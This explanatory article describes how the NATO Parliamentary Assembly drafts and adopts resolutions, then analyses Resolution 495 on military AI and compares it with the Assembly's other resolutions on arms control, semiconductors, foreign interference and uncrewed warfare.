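# NATO Parliamentary Assembly resolutions on artificial intelligence and emerging technologies

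## What is a NATO Parliamentary Assembly resolution, and how is it made?

A NATO Parliamentary Assembly resolution is a formal, non-binding statement in which legislators from NATO countries give a common view on a security matter and ask governments and parliaments to act on it. The Assembly adopts a handful of resolutions each year, on subjects ranging from missile defence to sexual violence in war. Several recent ones concern artificial intelligence, uncrewed weapons and defence innovation, including Resolution 495 of November 2024 on military AI. The Secretary General of NATO replies to each resolution in writing.

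### The Assembly and its members

Parliamentarians from NATO countries started the Assembly in 1955 as an annual conference. They acted on their own initiative; *Parlementaire Assemblee van de NAVO*, a report to the Belgian parliament, points out that the North Atlantic Treaty does not provide for such a body (Francken, 2024). According to NATO (2024), they wanted to give substance to the idea that the alliance was fundamentally a political one between democracies.

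The Assembly is separate from NATO. It has its own president, secretariat in Brussels and budget, which national parliaments and governments fund. The budget for 2025 was about €4.86 million, of which Belgium's share was €98,099. The Assembly also has its own secretary general, who is sometimes confused with NATO's. NATO's Secretary General is the one who replies to resolutions, and Mark Rutte took over that post in October 2024.

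The NATO Parliamentary Assembly has 281 delegates from 32 member countries. Legislators from partner countries bring the total to about 355. Larger member countries have more seats. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) gives the United States 36, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom 18 each, and the smallest members three each. Member countries had 269 delegates in total at that time, and the number has grown with the Alliance. Delegates from associate countries may speak and propose texts and amendments, but cannot vote.

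Governments make NATO's decisions in the North Atlantic Council. National parliaments approve defence budgets, and some have a direct say over sending troops abroad, but they have no seat in the Council. Article 2 of the Assembly's rules tasks it with linking NATO's authorities with these parliaments and strengthening parliamentary oversight of defence. Its delegates are legislators who are not members of a government. Each delegation must reflect the political balance of its parliament, including the opposition, so its votes may not reflect its government's position.

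Most of the work happens in five committees: Democracy and Security, Defence and Security, Economics and Security, Political, and Science and Technology. The Science and Technology Committee (STC) writes reports and drafts resolutions on technology and security. Under the 2021 rules, it was one of the two smallest, with 40 regular seats, seven of them American. Nine small countries could attend every committee but vote in only three or four of the five, so Estonia or Iceland, for example, might sit in the STC without a vote. The Standing Committee, in which the head of each national delegation has one vote, is above the five committees and approves the subjects they take up.

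### From a draft report to a vote

The Assembly meets twice a year, in a different country each time. In 2024, the spring session took place in Sofia in May and the annual session in Montréal from 22 to 25 November. A technology resolution is normally based on a report developed over both sessions.

The committee elects a legislator, called a rapporteur, to write the report. Each committee has a general rapporteur and may add special rapporteurs for particular subjects. None may hold the same office for more than three consecutive years. The Assembly's secretariat does much of the research. In spring, the rapporteur brings a preliminary draft to the committee. *Strengthening Alliance S&T Resilience* (Ghani, 2022), a British member's draft on the security of science and technology dated 9 May 2022, is a typical example. Its cover carries a notice that it represents only the rapporteur's views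 until the committee adopts it.

Over the summer the rapporteur revises the draft. The rules require rapporteurs to take account of their colleagues' comments from the spring, but "in whatever form they deem appropriate". At the annual session the committee debates the report, votes on amendments, and then adopts the report, takes note of it or rejects it. The Assembly publishes only reports that a committee has adopted.

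The rapporteur also presents the draft resolution, a separate and much shorter text. The secretariat must send it to the delegations at least four weeks before the meeting, which for Montréal meant late October, and supply translations a week later (the official languages are English and French).

An amendment in committee needs the signatures of three delegates from three different countries, or of one head of delegation acting for the whole delegation. The committee votes on the amendments first. If two amendments are incompatible, it starts with the one that departs further from the draft. The text then needs a simple majority of the votes cast to pass. In Montréal, the Belgian senator Viviane Teitelbaum proposed seven amendments to the draft of Resolution 491, on sexual violence in conflict, and according to Francken the committee adopted all seven unanimously.

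The plenary, the sitting of the whole Assembly, comes last. In Montréal in 2024, the STC debated its AI resolution on Sunday 24 November, with Clement of Luxembourg as special rapporteur, and the plenary adopted it the next day. These dates come from the Dutch delegation's account, the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van de Jaarvergadering 2024 te Montréal* (2025). The STC followed the same schedule in Lisbon in 2021, with the committee meeting on Sunday and the plenary on Monday, according to a news item on Nus Ghani's website. Because the two votes are only a day apart, most of the work on the wording presumably takes place in committee.

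The plenary can still alter a text. An amendment at this stage needs five delegates from at least three countries, or a head of delegation. Any delegate from a member country can demand a separate vote on a single paragraph, and the plenary can send a text back to its committee. Members vote as individuals, normally by holding up a card, and a simple majority is enough. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the text. Ten delegates can force a roll call, which records the votes by delegation. A show of hands gives no such breakdown, so for most resolutions there is unlikely to be a record of how each delegation voted.

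### After the vote

The secretariat publishes the text, and the Assembly circulates it to the governments and parliaments of member and associate countries. The Danish parliament filed the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO PA Policy recommendations 2024* (2024) among its own delegation's papers, and the Dutch delegation attached the same collection to its report on Montréal. The rules also charge the Standing Committee with taking "all possible steps" through the North Atlantic Council to have resolutions carried out, but give it no means of compelling anyone.

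In December 1967 the Council authorised NATO's Secretary General to study closer cooperation with the Assembly. According to NATO, one of the measures that followed was a written response to every recommendation and resolution from the plenary. Each year's responses appear in a single document early in the year after the vote. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Comments of the Secretary General of NATO* (2012), on the texts of 2011, dates from January 2012, and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Comments of the Secretary General of NATO* (2020), on those of 2019, dates from February 2020. Both reprint the resolutions, so a search can turn up the Assembly's words in a document with the Secretary General's name on the cover.

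David Hobbs, then the Assembly's secretary general, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2018 that it was "unthinkable" for a formal response not to come (openparliament.ca, 2018). The written rules, however, mention the expectation of a reply only for a "recommendation" in the narrow sense, a text that the Assembly addresses to the North Atlantic Council. NATO has replied to resolutions as a matter of practice since the 1960s.

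### What a resolution is, and what it is not

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's rules define a resolution as a formal expression of the Assembly's view, which it may address to governments, parliaments or international organisations. The Assembly describes its policy recommendations, the collective name for a year's resolutions and declarations, as not binding. Under Article 31 of the rules, delegates act on their own responsibility and their statements do not bind their governments or parliaments, so a country is not committed to a resolution even if its whole delegation voted for it.

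A NATO Parliamentary Assembly resolution records the majority opinion of the delegates who voted on it. No national parliament votes on the text, so the Assembly claims rather more than the procedure supports when it presents its reports and resolutions as the collective voice of NATO member parliaments.

Resolutions usually address "member governments and parliaments of the North Atlantic Alliance". Every delegate belongs to one of those parliaments, so the legislators who adopt a resolution are also addressing their own chambers, where they can question ministers, amend budgets and propose laws. The Assembly has none of those powers, so a resolution can have legal consequences only if someone acts on its requests at the national level.

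A declaration is no more binding than a resolution and differs from it mainly in how it reaches the plenary. A member presents it there directly, at the president's request and with the Standing Committee's approval, and no specialised committee votes on it first. The Assembly tends to use declarations for subjects that concern several committees. In Sofia in May 2024, it adopted two declarations, one on Ukraine and one addressed to the heads of state and government who were about to meet in Washington.

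Unlike a resolution, a committee report is a long document that argues a case and has a named author and a bibliography. The committee adopts it without a plenary vote. A report may contain a sharper proposal than the resolution that grew out of it, but that proposal becomes the Assembly's position only if it also appears in the text the plenary adopted.

### How to read the text

Resolutions vary little from the layout used in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024). Each is one long sentence that begins "The Assembly," and continues through numbered paragraphs. All but the last form the preamble, which sets out views, and each of these opens with a word such as "Recognising", "Welcoming" or "Stressing". The last numbered paragraph has the verb in capitals, "URGES", followed by the addressees and a lettered list of requests. Resolution 494, on NATO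 after the Washington summit, has 17 paragraphs of preamble and 17 requests, from a to q.

The distinction between the preamble and the list of requests matters when someone claims that the Assembly "called for" something. The list of what Allied governments and parliaments should do begins only after "URGES", and a need that the Assembly affirms in the preamble may have no matching request in that list. Preambles do sometimes contain requests, though. For example, in the preamble of its Washington declaration, the Assembly urged the Georgian authorities to withdraw a law on foreign influence.

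Each resolution has a number under its title. Resolutions and declarations are numbered in one series, so the 2024 texts are Declarations 489 and 490 and Resolutions 491 to 495. The comments on the 2011 texts begin with Resolution 387, which implies an average of about eight texts a year from 2011 to 2024.

An asterisk beside the title or number leads to a footnote with the place and date of adoption. For a resolution, the footnote also names the committee that presented the text; the footnotes to the two declarations of 2024 mention no committee. The footnotes are worth checking because even official accounts can be wrong. The Dutch delegation's report places the adoption of Declarations 489 and 490 in Montréal, but their footnotes give Sofia, 27 May. Most policy recommendations date from the annual session, but the NATO Parliamentary Assembly also lists texts from the spring sessions in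 Dayton, Ohio, in May 2025 and Vilnius in June 2026, so the season doesn't reliably indicate what kind of business the plenary did.

The pattern of the document codes can be worked out from the documents themselves. In "180 STC 24 E rev. 1 fin", 180 is a serial number, STC the committee, 24 the year and E the language, English; the rest marks a first revision and, it seems, the final version. SESA in place of STC indicates the annual session, and SESP the spring session. The code identifies a working paper and can change before publication. Declaration 490 refers to the Ukraine declaration as "033 SC 24 E rev.2", with SC evidently standing for the Standing Committee, while the published text is Declaration 489. The number in the running series is therefore safer to cite.

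These marks also help to identify imitations. ANTS's *Resolution on AI in military* (2025), which turns up in searches for the Assembly's work on AI, begins "The Assembly," and continues in numbered paragraphs, as Assembly resolutions do. It appears to be an exercise and should not be cited as an Assembly text. It has no resolution number under the title, its English is faulty in places ("Concerning many AI-related products"), and it is dated March 2025, two months before that year's spring session.

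## What does the 2024 resolution on military AI ask governments to do?

Resolution 495, "Harnessing Opportunities of the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain", asks Allied governments and parliaments to work together to bring AI into their armed forces and to keep its use within legal and ethical limits. It has twelve preamble paragraphs and ten requests, labelled a to j. None of the requests has a deadline, a budget or a named body responsible for it. The Assembly's two firmest positions, on a convention for autonomous weapons and on human control over nuclear weapons, appear only in the preamble.

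### The report behind the resolution

The resolution grew out of a report on NATO and AI by the STC's special rapporteur, Sven Clement of Luxembourg. According to the Bundestag's account of the committee's session in Montréal, Clement described several military uses of AI and the difficulties they raise in procurement, technology, law, ethics and interoperability (the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together). Clement told the committee that the aim was a universal standard for the military use of AI.

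The resolution includes most of these themes. Interoperability is the subject of request b, law and ethics appear in several others, and the universal standard became request j. No request is devoted to procurement. The Assembly asks governments to invest in AI companies and favour certain start-ups, but not to change how their defence ministries buy software. The resolution also omits AI-driven disinformation, although Ales Rezar of Slovenia raised it in the committee and Clement answered that institutions and media literacy needed strengthening.

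The resolution also uses more confident language than the report. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's published report opens by stating that experts believe AI in military systems "has the potential to revolutionise warfare". The resolution's second paragraph states that AI "will revolutionise warfare", without attributing the claim to experts.

The committee received only three amendments to Clement's draft resolution and adopted all of them in reworded form. Three other resolutions at the same session drew between 15 and 18 amendments each, so the adopted text on AI is probably close to the draft. The final vote was unanimous. A year later, Clement drafted Resolution 503, on uncrewed warfare.

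### NATO's principles and AI strategies

Much of the resolution rests on documents that Allied governments had already agreed. In paragraph 6 the Assembly welcomes NATO's revised AI strategy and reaffirms the Principles of Responsible Use, which date from the first strategy, in 2021. NATO lists six:

- Lawfulness: Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
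- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and responsibility clearly lies with a human.
- Explainability and traceability: applications are "appropriately understandable", and NATO or national authorities can verify and assess them.
- Reliability: each application has a well-defined use, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within that use for as long as it is in service.
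- Governability: people can interact with a system appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

These principles closely follow five that the US Defense Department already had, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) points out. They apply to every kind of AI, from software that schedules aircraft repairs to software that guides a missile. NATO treats them as a baseline, and they do not override a country's existing commitments.

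The word "appropriate" and its variants leave much to each government's judgment. Under the principles, a weapon that selects its own targets could be acceptable if its use is lawful, a human is responsible for it and someone can switch it off. An Ally can therefore reaffirm all six principles and still oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons.

NATO released a summary of the revised strategy on 10 July 2024, during the Washington summit. The strategy has the same four aims as the first, with small changes, but nine intended outcomes instead of six. The main reason for the update was generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. NATO wants to use such tools, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It also plans an Alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI, based partly on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups.

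Resolution 495 mentions neither generative AI nor testing. The omission of testing is arguably the biggest gap in the requests, because without testing a government has little way of knowing whether a system meets the principles the Assembly reaffirms.

### The ten requests

The Assembly rarely spells out what would count as meeting a request. The right-hand column below is therefore an interpretation.

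| Subject | Request | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technological edge | a. Advance joint work on civilian and military AI | Take part in shared research and projects, with attention to the operational, ethical and legal difficulties |
| Standards and data | b. Continue developing and enforcing joint standards | Adopt common data formats, write the standards into contracts, and decide which military data Allies may use |
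| Commercial innovation | c. Invest in an innovative AI "ecosystem" and assess the risks of civilian products | Fund companies, and have engineers, lawyers and officers review a commercial product before the forces use it |
| A minimum for every Ally | f. Ensure that all Allies reach a minimum level of AI adaptation | Pay for basic staff, data and computing, or help a smaller Ally to do so |
| Governance that keeps pace | e. Work towards a coherent framework across NATO and its members | Turn principles into checks that staff carry out, and revise them as the technology changes |
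| Regulation | g. Build on existing approaches to regulating military AI | Extend national rules on military AI, or write some |
| Ethical oversight | h. Involve military, civilian and regulatory representatives | Set up a mixed review body, and favour start-ups that comply with NATO's principles |
| Public trust | d. Raise awareness of AI's role in the armed forces | Explain in public where the forces use AI and under what limits |
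| Alignment with the EU | i. Hold a structured dialogue with the EU and other partners | Press for regular talks, and compare the main AI documents of both organisations |
| Universal norms | j. Continue to support norms and standards for military AI | Back work on the subject at the UN and at the REAIM summits |

Most governments could claim to meet several of these requests without doing anything new. A government can meet request a by taking part in joint AI projects while "being cognisant" of the challenges, and every Ally already belongs to NATO's own programmes.

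In request b, the Assembly goes further into practical problems and names three: misaligned data, data sovereignty and gaps in system integration. If two armies label the vehicles in their drone footage differently, a recognition system trained on one army's footage may work poorly for the other, and combining the footage would take a lot of relabelling. Data sovereignty, a country's control over where its data is kept and who may use it, can prevent countries from exchanging data at all. "Enforcing" is an unusually strong verb for the Assembly to use here, since NATO standards depend on each country to apply them.

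Request f, on a minimum level of AI adaptation, would probably cost the smaller Allies the most. The rapporteur came from one of them, which may not be a coincidence. The Assembly does not define the minimum, which could mean anything from a few trained officers to secure computing that can run Allied software. NATO's revised strategy is more exact. It provides for "measurable steps" to integrate AI through commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which Allies agree what forces and equipment each will supply.

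Requests c and h both concern companies. The revised strategy also recognises that civilian products can bring technical and governance problems into military use. A program that summarises office documents well may be unsafe for summarising intelligence reports, where one wrong detail could affect the choice of a target. Request c asks for a "cross-functional" risk assessment, meaning one that draws on several kinds of expertise. Request h asks for outside representatives, a more diverse workforce and private expertise to reduce bias. Much of that private expertise belongs to the firms that sell the systems, a conflict of interest that the Assembly does not address. The last clause of request h, on giving priority to start-ups that respect NATO's ethical and legal principles, is its most usable part, because a government could make respect for those principles a condition of its grants.

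The Assembly asks governments to raise public awareness in order "to build trust and legitimacy", which mixes informing people with persuading them. It also asks governments to ensure that the use of AI is ethical. It does not ask them to publish a list of the AI systems their forces use or of those systems' failures.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Harnessing opportunities of the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024) does not ask governments to report to parliaments. This is surprising, because in paragraph 5 the Assembly observes that the pace of innovation makes civilian oversight harder and that most AI regulation leaves out defence. Parliaments are also among the resolution's addressees, and the presidency of the Italian Senate received it on 11 December 2024. The closest provision is request h, which asks for oversight bodies with military, civilian and regulatory members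 but does not reserve a place for legislators.

The request for a dialogue with the EU about ethical standards has a similar difficulty. The EU's main law on AI exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the dialogue would have to rely on other EU documents, and the Assembly does not name any. Twenty-three of the 32 Allies are EU members and could raise the matter in both organisations.

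### A convention on autonomous weapons

In paragraph 3, the Assembly reaffirms the need for "an international convention governing" AI in lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. "Reaffirming" implies an earlier position, and the Assembly had dealt with arms control and new technologies in Resolution 472 in 2021. "Governing" could mean banning all such weapons, banning some of them, or only setting conditions for their use.

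The resolution does not ask governments to negotiate or sign this convention. The closest request, j, is to support "inclusive and universal norms and standards" for using military AI ethically, legally and responsibly. This is weaker than asking for a convention, since norms need not be binding. It also has a different subject, because it covers all military AI, most of which is not weaponry, including AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and planning.

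International discussions are divided in a similar way. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons for years. In late 2024, the UN General Assembly widened the debate with a resolution on military AI beyond weapons. UNIDIR credits initiatives outside the UN, including the REAIM summits, with preparing the way.

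Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. A group of government experts has been working on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The Assembly went further than the group's mandate in paragraph 3, where it had already settled on a convention.

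Allied governments have been divided on whether autonomous weapons need new rules. The United States and the United Kingdom have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. France, Germany and several other European Allies have favoured a two-tier approach that would ban weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulate the others. NATO's own text on autonomous systems refers to a "responsible approach to development and use of autonomy", which is compatible with either view.

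This makes it more interesting that the STC voted unanimously for a text that affirms the need for a convention. At least one American legislator, Rich McCormick, spoke at the same sitting. Legislators do not have to follow their governments, and the paragraph was also easier to accept because it did not ask those governments to do anything.

The wider debate at the UN is at an earlier stage. In the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace*, member states recognise the need for "a shared understanding" of the technology's effects. They then ask the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on matters other than autonomous weapons. Replying was an easy way for Allies to act on request j within five months of the Montréal vote. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its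 implications for international peace* (2025) lists replies from 31 countries, only ten of them Allies. France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied, but the United States, Canada and Turkey are not on the list. The EU also replied, which may explain why some of its members did not.

In Resolution 495, the Assembly doubts that China or Russia will abide by international initiatives on responsible military AI. Its evidence, in paragraph 11, is that China attended the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024 but did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document on the responsible use of military AI. This is thin support for a prediction about China, and the Assembly gives no example for Russia. The paragraph is also hard to reconcile with the request for "universal" norms, which would have to include both countries.

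The Netherlands launched a commission of experts, GC REAIM, at the first REAIM summit in 2023. The commission published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. It also sent its views to the UN, so the REAIM and UN processes overlap.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In paragraph 12, the last before the requests, the Assembly affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NATO mentions neither nuclear weapons nor a treaty on autonomous weapons in the published summaries of its two AI strategies, so the Assembly went beyond the documents it was welcoming on both subjects.

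According to the White House, President Biden and President Xi had affirmed the same need in nearly identical terms nine days before the vote. China had therefore accepted this principle, although it had not endorsed the Blueprint.

The paragraph covers only the decision to use the weapons, which leaves out a large part of the problem. An AI system could misread satellite data as a missile launch, and a president with a few minutes to respond might order a strike because of that warning. A human would have made the decision, but on false information from a machine. Governments that wrote to the UN were concerned that AI may shorten the time for a decision and that people may trust it too much. Several were also worried about AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems.

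According to the United Nations, some nuclear-armed states have committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. "Informing" would include analysing warning data, and "executing" would include the steps that follow an order. The United States, the United Kingdom and France, NATO's three nuclear powers, made this commitment in 2022, so paragraph 12 asks them for less than they had already promised.

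The Assembly does not define human control in either context. Defining it is partly a technical question. In January 2026 the NATO Science and Technology Organization, which the Assembly praises in paragraph 8, released a study of "meaningful human control" in military AI. The study examines how to balance human decisions with increasingly autonomous systems, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

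### Is the text weak, or is this the price of agreement?

The resolution can be called weak because a government cannot fail to meet most of its requests. They ask for effort, such as to "work towards" a framework, "strive for" a balance, or "continue to strongly support" norms. They set no dates or measures, so a legislator who returns to the subject two years later has nothing to check. The Assembly's clearest positions are in the part of the text that makes no requests.

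The resolution's broad wording is defensible because the text had to suit delegations from 32 countries with very different armed forces and different views on a treaty. A deadline for AI adoption that is easy for the United States to meet could be impossible for Montenegro, and a request to negotiate a convention would probably have split the vote. The Assembly's rules require only a majority, but a resolution that passes narrowly has less influence on governments. Broad wording also stays relevant for longer in a field where the technology changes every few months.

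The other texts from Montréal count against part of this defence. In Resolution 494, which the same delegations adopted the same day, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly asks for a common approach to Russia "by the next Summit in the Netherlands", defence spending of at least 2% of GDP and a Centre for Democratic Resilience at NATO's headquarters. The Assembly can evidently agree on dates, figures and institutions. But governments had already accepted the spending figure, and NATO had published no comparable figure for AI that the Assembly could repeat.

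The request for the centre also shows that a specific request can still fail. The Bundestag reports that Boris Ruge, standing in as NATO's deputy secretary general, admitted to the delegates in Montréal that Allies had no consensus on setting it up. The Assembly at least learned that its request had failed, and Theo Francken, one of its vice-presidents, could tell Ruge that the Assembly was disappointed.

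Disagreement between the delegations probably explains why the convention stayed in the preamble, but it does not explain well why the requests are not more precise. The resolution could have asked each defence ministry to report to its parliament every year on its use of AI. That request would have suited both large and small Allies, and nobody would have had to take a position on autonomous weapons. The draft had only three amendments, so there is little sign that delegates tried and failed to make the requests more precise.

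## How do the other technology resolutions compare?

Of the six texts below, only Resolution 495 is mainly about AI, and only it affirms the need for a convention on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's other technology resolutions treat AI as one item among several or leave it out. Resolutions 498 and 499 have wider subjects, but they contain requests on AI and drones that are missing from Resolution 503, which the plenary adopted on the same day.

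| Resolution | Date | Committee | Subject | AI or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 472 | 11 October 2021 | Science and Technology | Arms control and new technologies | Both appear in a footnote, in a list of seven technologies |
| 493 | 25 November 2024 | Economics and Security | Semiconductors, supply chains and technology controls | AI as a "force multiplier" and a source of tension over trade |
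| 495 | 25 November 2024 | Science and Technology | Military AI | The whole text |
| 498 | 13 October 2025 | Democracy and Security | Foreign interference | A request to regulate AI against misuse in hostile information operations |
| 499 | 13 October 2025 | Defence and Security | Deterrence after the summit in The Hague | No mention of AI; several requests on drones |
| 503 | 13 October 2025 | Science and Technology | Uncrewed warfare | No mention of AI; one mention of autonomy |

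### The technological edge, 2017 to 2020

The STC was worried about NATO losing its lead in technology well before it drafted a resolution on military AI. In Bucharest on 9 October 2017, the plenary adopted the committee's resolution "Maintaining NATO's Technological Edge", according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. The American legislator Thomas Marino had written a report on the same theme, *Maintaining NATO's Technology Edge* (2017), which described a rising China and a Russia that had again become a strategic competitor. Radio Romania International reported that Marino's text treated AI as something that might upset the strategic balance in the long term. Marino told the committee that NATO's armed forces "often struggle to keep up with the pace of innovation", according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Military tech edge at risk, NATO member governments warned* (2017).

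The following year's resolutions included one on maintaining the science and technology edge and making the Alliance more agile, according to the foreword to *Policy Recommendations* by DCAF and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. (DCAF is a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces and police.) A 2018 report by Leona Alleslev of Canada had the same theme. In October 2019 the committee adopted a report by Matej Tonin of Slovenia on AI in NATO's armed forces. Resolution 459, from the same year, dealt with cyber defence instead, so Resolution 495 came five years after Tonin's report.

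Alleslev returned to the theme in September 2020, at an online meeting of 38 parliamentarians. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation* (2020), Alleslev argued that Allies were still unsurpassed in many fields of research, and that their real race was to adopt technology. Private companies now drove most technical progress, and armed forces were slow to buy and use the results. The Assembly later made a similar diagnosis about both AI and drones.

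Resolutions 472, 493, 495 and 503 all use the phrase "technological edge", but the Assembly does not explain in any of them how to tell whether NATO has one. The phrase might mean better research, more weapons in service or faster adoption, and a country can be strong in one of these but weak in another, such as having excellent laboratories but very few drones.

### Resolution 472: arms control and new technologies

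Nus Ghani, the British member who drafted Resolution 472, accused Russia and China of developing military technologies "behind a veil of secrecy". The resolution's subjects range from nuclear treaties to weapons in space and bioterrorism. Only three of its 13 requests deal with emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), NATO's term for a group of new technologies that includes AI. The last three concern biological threats, the subject of a report that Sven Clement wrote for the committee that year.

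The preamble to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Reviving Arms Control in a Dynamic Strategic Environment* (2021) presents emerging technologies as both a danger and a help to arms control. Paragraph 6 warns that they may challenge existing agreements and undermine strategic stability, where no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Paragraph 7 adds that they may also make verification "more comprehensive and effective". The Assembly gives no examples.

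An arms control treaty works only if the parties can define what they are limiting and check that the others comply. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia whose extension the Assembly applauded in 2021, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to count them. Software is much harder to inspect. Two otherwise identical drones may differ in whether the program waits for a person's approval before an attack, and the owner could change that setting after inspectors left.

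Hypersonic weapons pose a separate danger because of their speed. They fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. Susan Davis, an American member, presented a draft report on them at the 2020 meeting. She said that one could travel 2,000 km in roughly the time a subsonic weapon needs for 150 km. A government with so little warning may feel it has to decide how to respond before it knows what is coming. Davis wanted NATO to study what this meant for arms control as well as missile defence.

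The same kinds of technology could help inspectors. A program can compare satellite images of thousands of sites and pick out the few that have changed, far faster than human analysts could. It would also produce false alarms, and an accused government could reject a finding that nobody can explain. AI is therefore likely to be more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a violation.

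The three requests differ a good deal in strength:

- Request g asks Allies to "jointly explore preliminary rules-of-the-road, standards, and norms" for the worldwide use of EDTs in military systems.
- Request h asks them to evaluate how the parties to agreements could use EDTs for verification.
- Request i asks them to increase funding for research and development, especially on seven EDTs from a NATO strategy.

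A footnote to request i lists the seven technologies: AI, data and computing, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonics, and space. This is the only place where AI appears. The Assembly therefore asked for more money for AI research by name, while its request for rules covered AI only as part of a broad category. It asked governments to "increase" funding but only to "explore" preliminary rules.

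The two requests are compatible. The Assembly argues in paragraph 12 that arms control and deterrence must go together. A country with no expertise in a technology would also negotiate badly about it. But a parliament can check whether a research budget has grown, while it would struggle to show that its government had failed to explore something.

In Resolution 495, adopted in 2024, the Assembly speaks of "reaffirming" the need for a convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons, but that earlier position did not come from Resolution 472. The 2021 text contains no such call, and its only reference to autonomous weapons is the word "autonomy" in the footnote. Between request g and the 2024 paragraph, the Assembly moved from exploring preliminary rules to affirming the need for a treaty. It also moved the matter from the requests to the preamble, so the stronger position came without a request.

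### Resolution 493: chips and technology controls

Resolution 493, adopted by the plenary on the same day as Resolution 495, came from the Economics and Security Committee and concerns access to technology more than its use. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2024) notes in it that at least 92% of the capacity for making the most advanced semiconductors is in Taiwan, and that China uses legal and illegal means to acquire sensitive Western technology. The Assembly asks governments to coordinate export controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses, enforce sanctions, and prevent inbound and outbound investments from spreading sensitive technology. It also warns against controls so strict that they hold back innovation and raise prices, but does not suggest where the limit lies. Because AI depends on advanced chips, these requests may affect military AI as much as anything in Resolution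 495, which does not mention chips. The STC also had a report on semiconductors that year, by Njall Trausti Fridbertsson of Iceland. The two resolutions overlap in one request, request k of Resolution 493, which asks for support for NATO's efforts to establish international principles of responsible use for new technologies.

### Resolution 503: uncrewed warfare

Resolution 503, "Preparing NATO for the Future of Uncrewed Warfare", dates from the annual session in Ljubljana, Slovenia. Uncrewed systems are drones and other vehicles with no one aboard, whether remotely controlled or autonomous. Clement, as acting rapporteur, presented a report on the same subject, which the committee adopted at that session. It begins by observing that the growing use of uncrewed systems is rapidly changing battlefield tactics. In 2023, Joe Weingarten of Germany had written a report for the committee on robotics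 and autonomous systems, noting that fitting them into existing forces remained difficult.

#### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly describes drone attacks as a possible "financial and industrial denial-of-service attack" (*Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025*, 2025). In computing, a denial-of-service attack floods a server with so many requests that it cannot serve anyone else. Drones can do something similar to air defences, because the missiles that shoot them down often cost far more than the drones.

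In an example with invented figures, 100 drones at $50,000 each cost the attacker $5 million, while firing one $1 million missile at each drone costs the defender $100 million. Shooting may still be sensible, since a drone that hits a power station can do more than $1 million of damage. Production is the harder limit, because a defender who uses up missiles faster than factories can replace them will have none left for the aircraft and ballistic missiles they were built to stop.

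None of the eight requests in Resolution 503 addresses this problem directly. The Assembly does not ask for cheaper interceptors, and it suggests more exercises like NATO's test of counter-drone equipment only in the preamble. Its requests on drone defence are in Resolution 499, from the Defence and Security Committee, where it asks governments to invest in drone defences, support a "drone wall" along the Alliance's eastern flank using Ukrainian expertise, and agree on revised NATO rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force.

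Resolution 499 also includes a figure, which is rare in these texts. The Assembly wants Allies to have at least five times as many air and missile defence systems. More systems would close gaps in coverage, but the cost of each shot would stay the same, so the asymmetry would remain unless many of the new systems were of a cheaper kind.

#### What the Assembly took from Ukraine

In paragraph 6, the Assembly applauds Ukraine for an online marketplace where soldiers can order military technology when they need it. This moves purchasing decisions from a ministry to the units at the front. It should help Ukraine respond faster to changes in Russian tactics, because the people who notice the changes also place the orders.

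What the Assembly asks Allies to do is more limited. Request d concerns structures that can keep up with rapid cycles of "measures, counter-measures and counter-counter-measures": one side introduces a drone, the other learns to jam it, and the first adapts the drone. Soldiers should be able to deal directly with developers and producers. Production should be able to grow quickly, partly with 3D printers close to the front. (Clement had written a report on 3D printing and new materials in 2023.)

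The Assembly does not ask for a marketplace or for units to have their own budgets. Allied countries at peace have procurement rules that protect against waste and corruption, and national parliaments approve the spending. Legislators may have been reluctant to recommend a system that would reduce their control, although the Assembly gives no reason in the text.

The other requests are mostly about fitting drones into existing forces:

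- Under request b, Allies should check continuously that their systems work together and do not get in each other's way, and that they can share the sky with civilian aircraft in peacetime.
- Under request c, they should set and enforce standards for connecting drones to older equipment, and include uncrewed systems in all Allied exercises.
- Under request e, they should continue to remove barriers to defence trade among Allies and cooperate with partners such as Ukraine.
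- Under requests g and h, they should bring national purchases into line with the NATO Defence Planning Process and treat drones as an addition to crewed forces, "not as an either/or".

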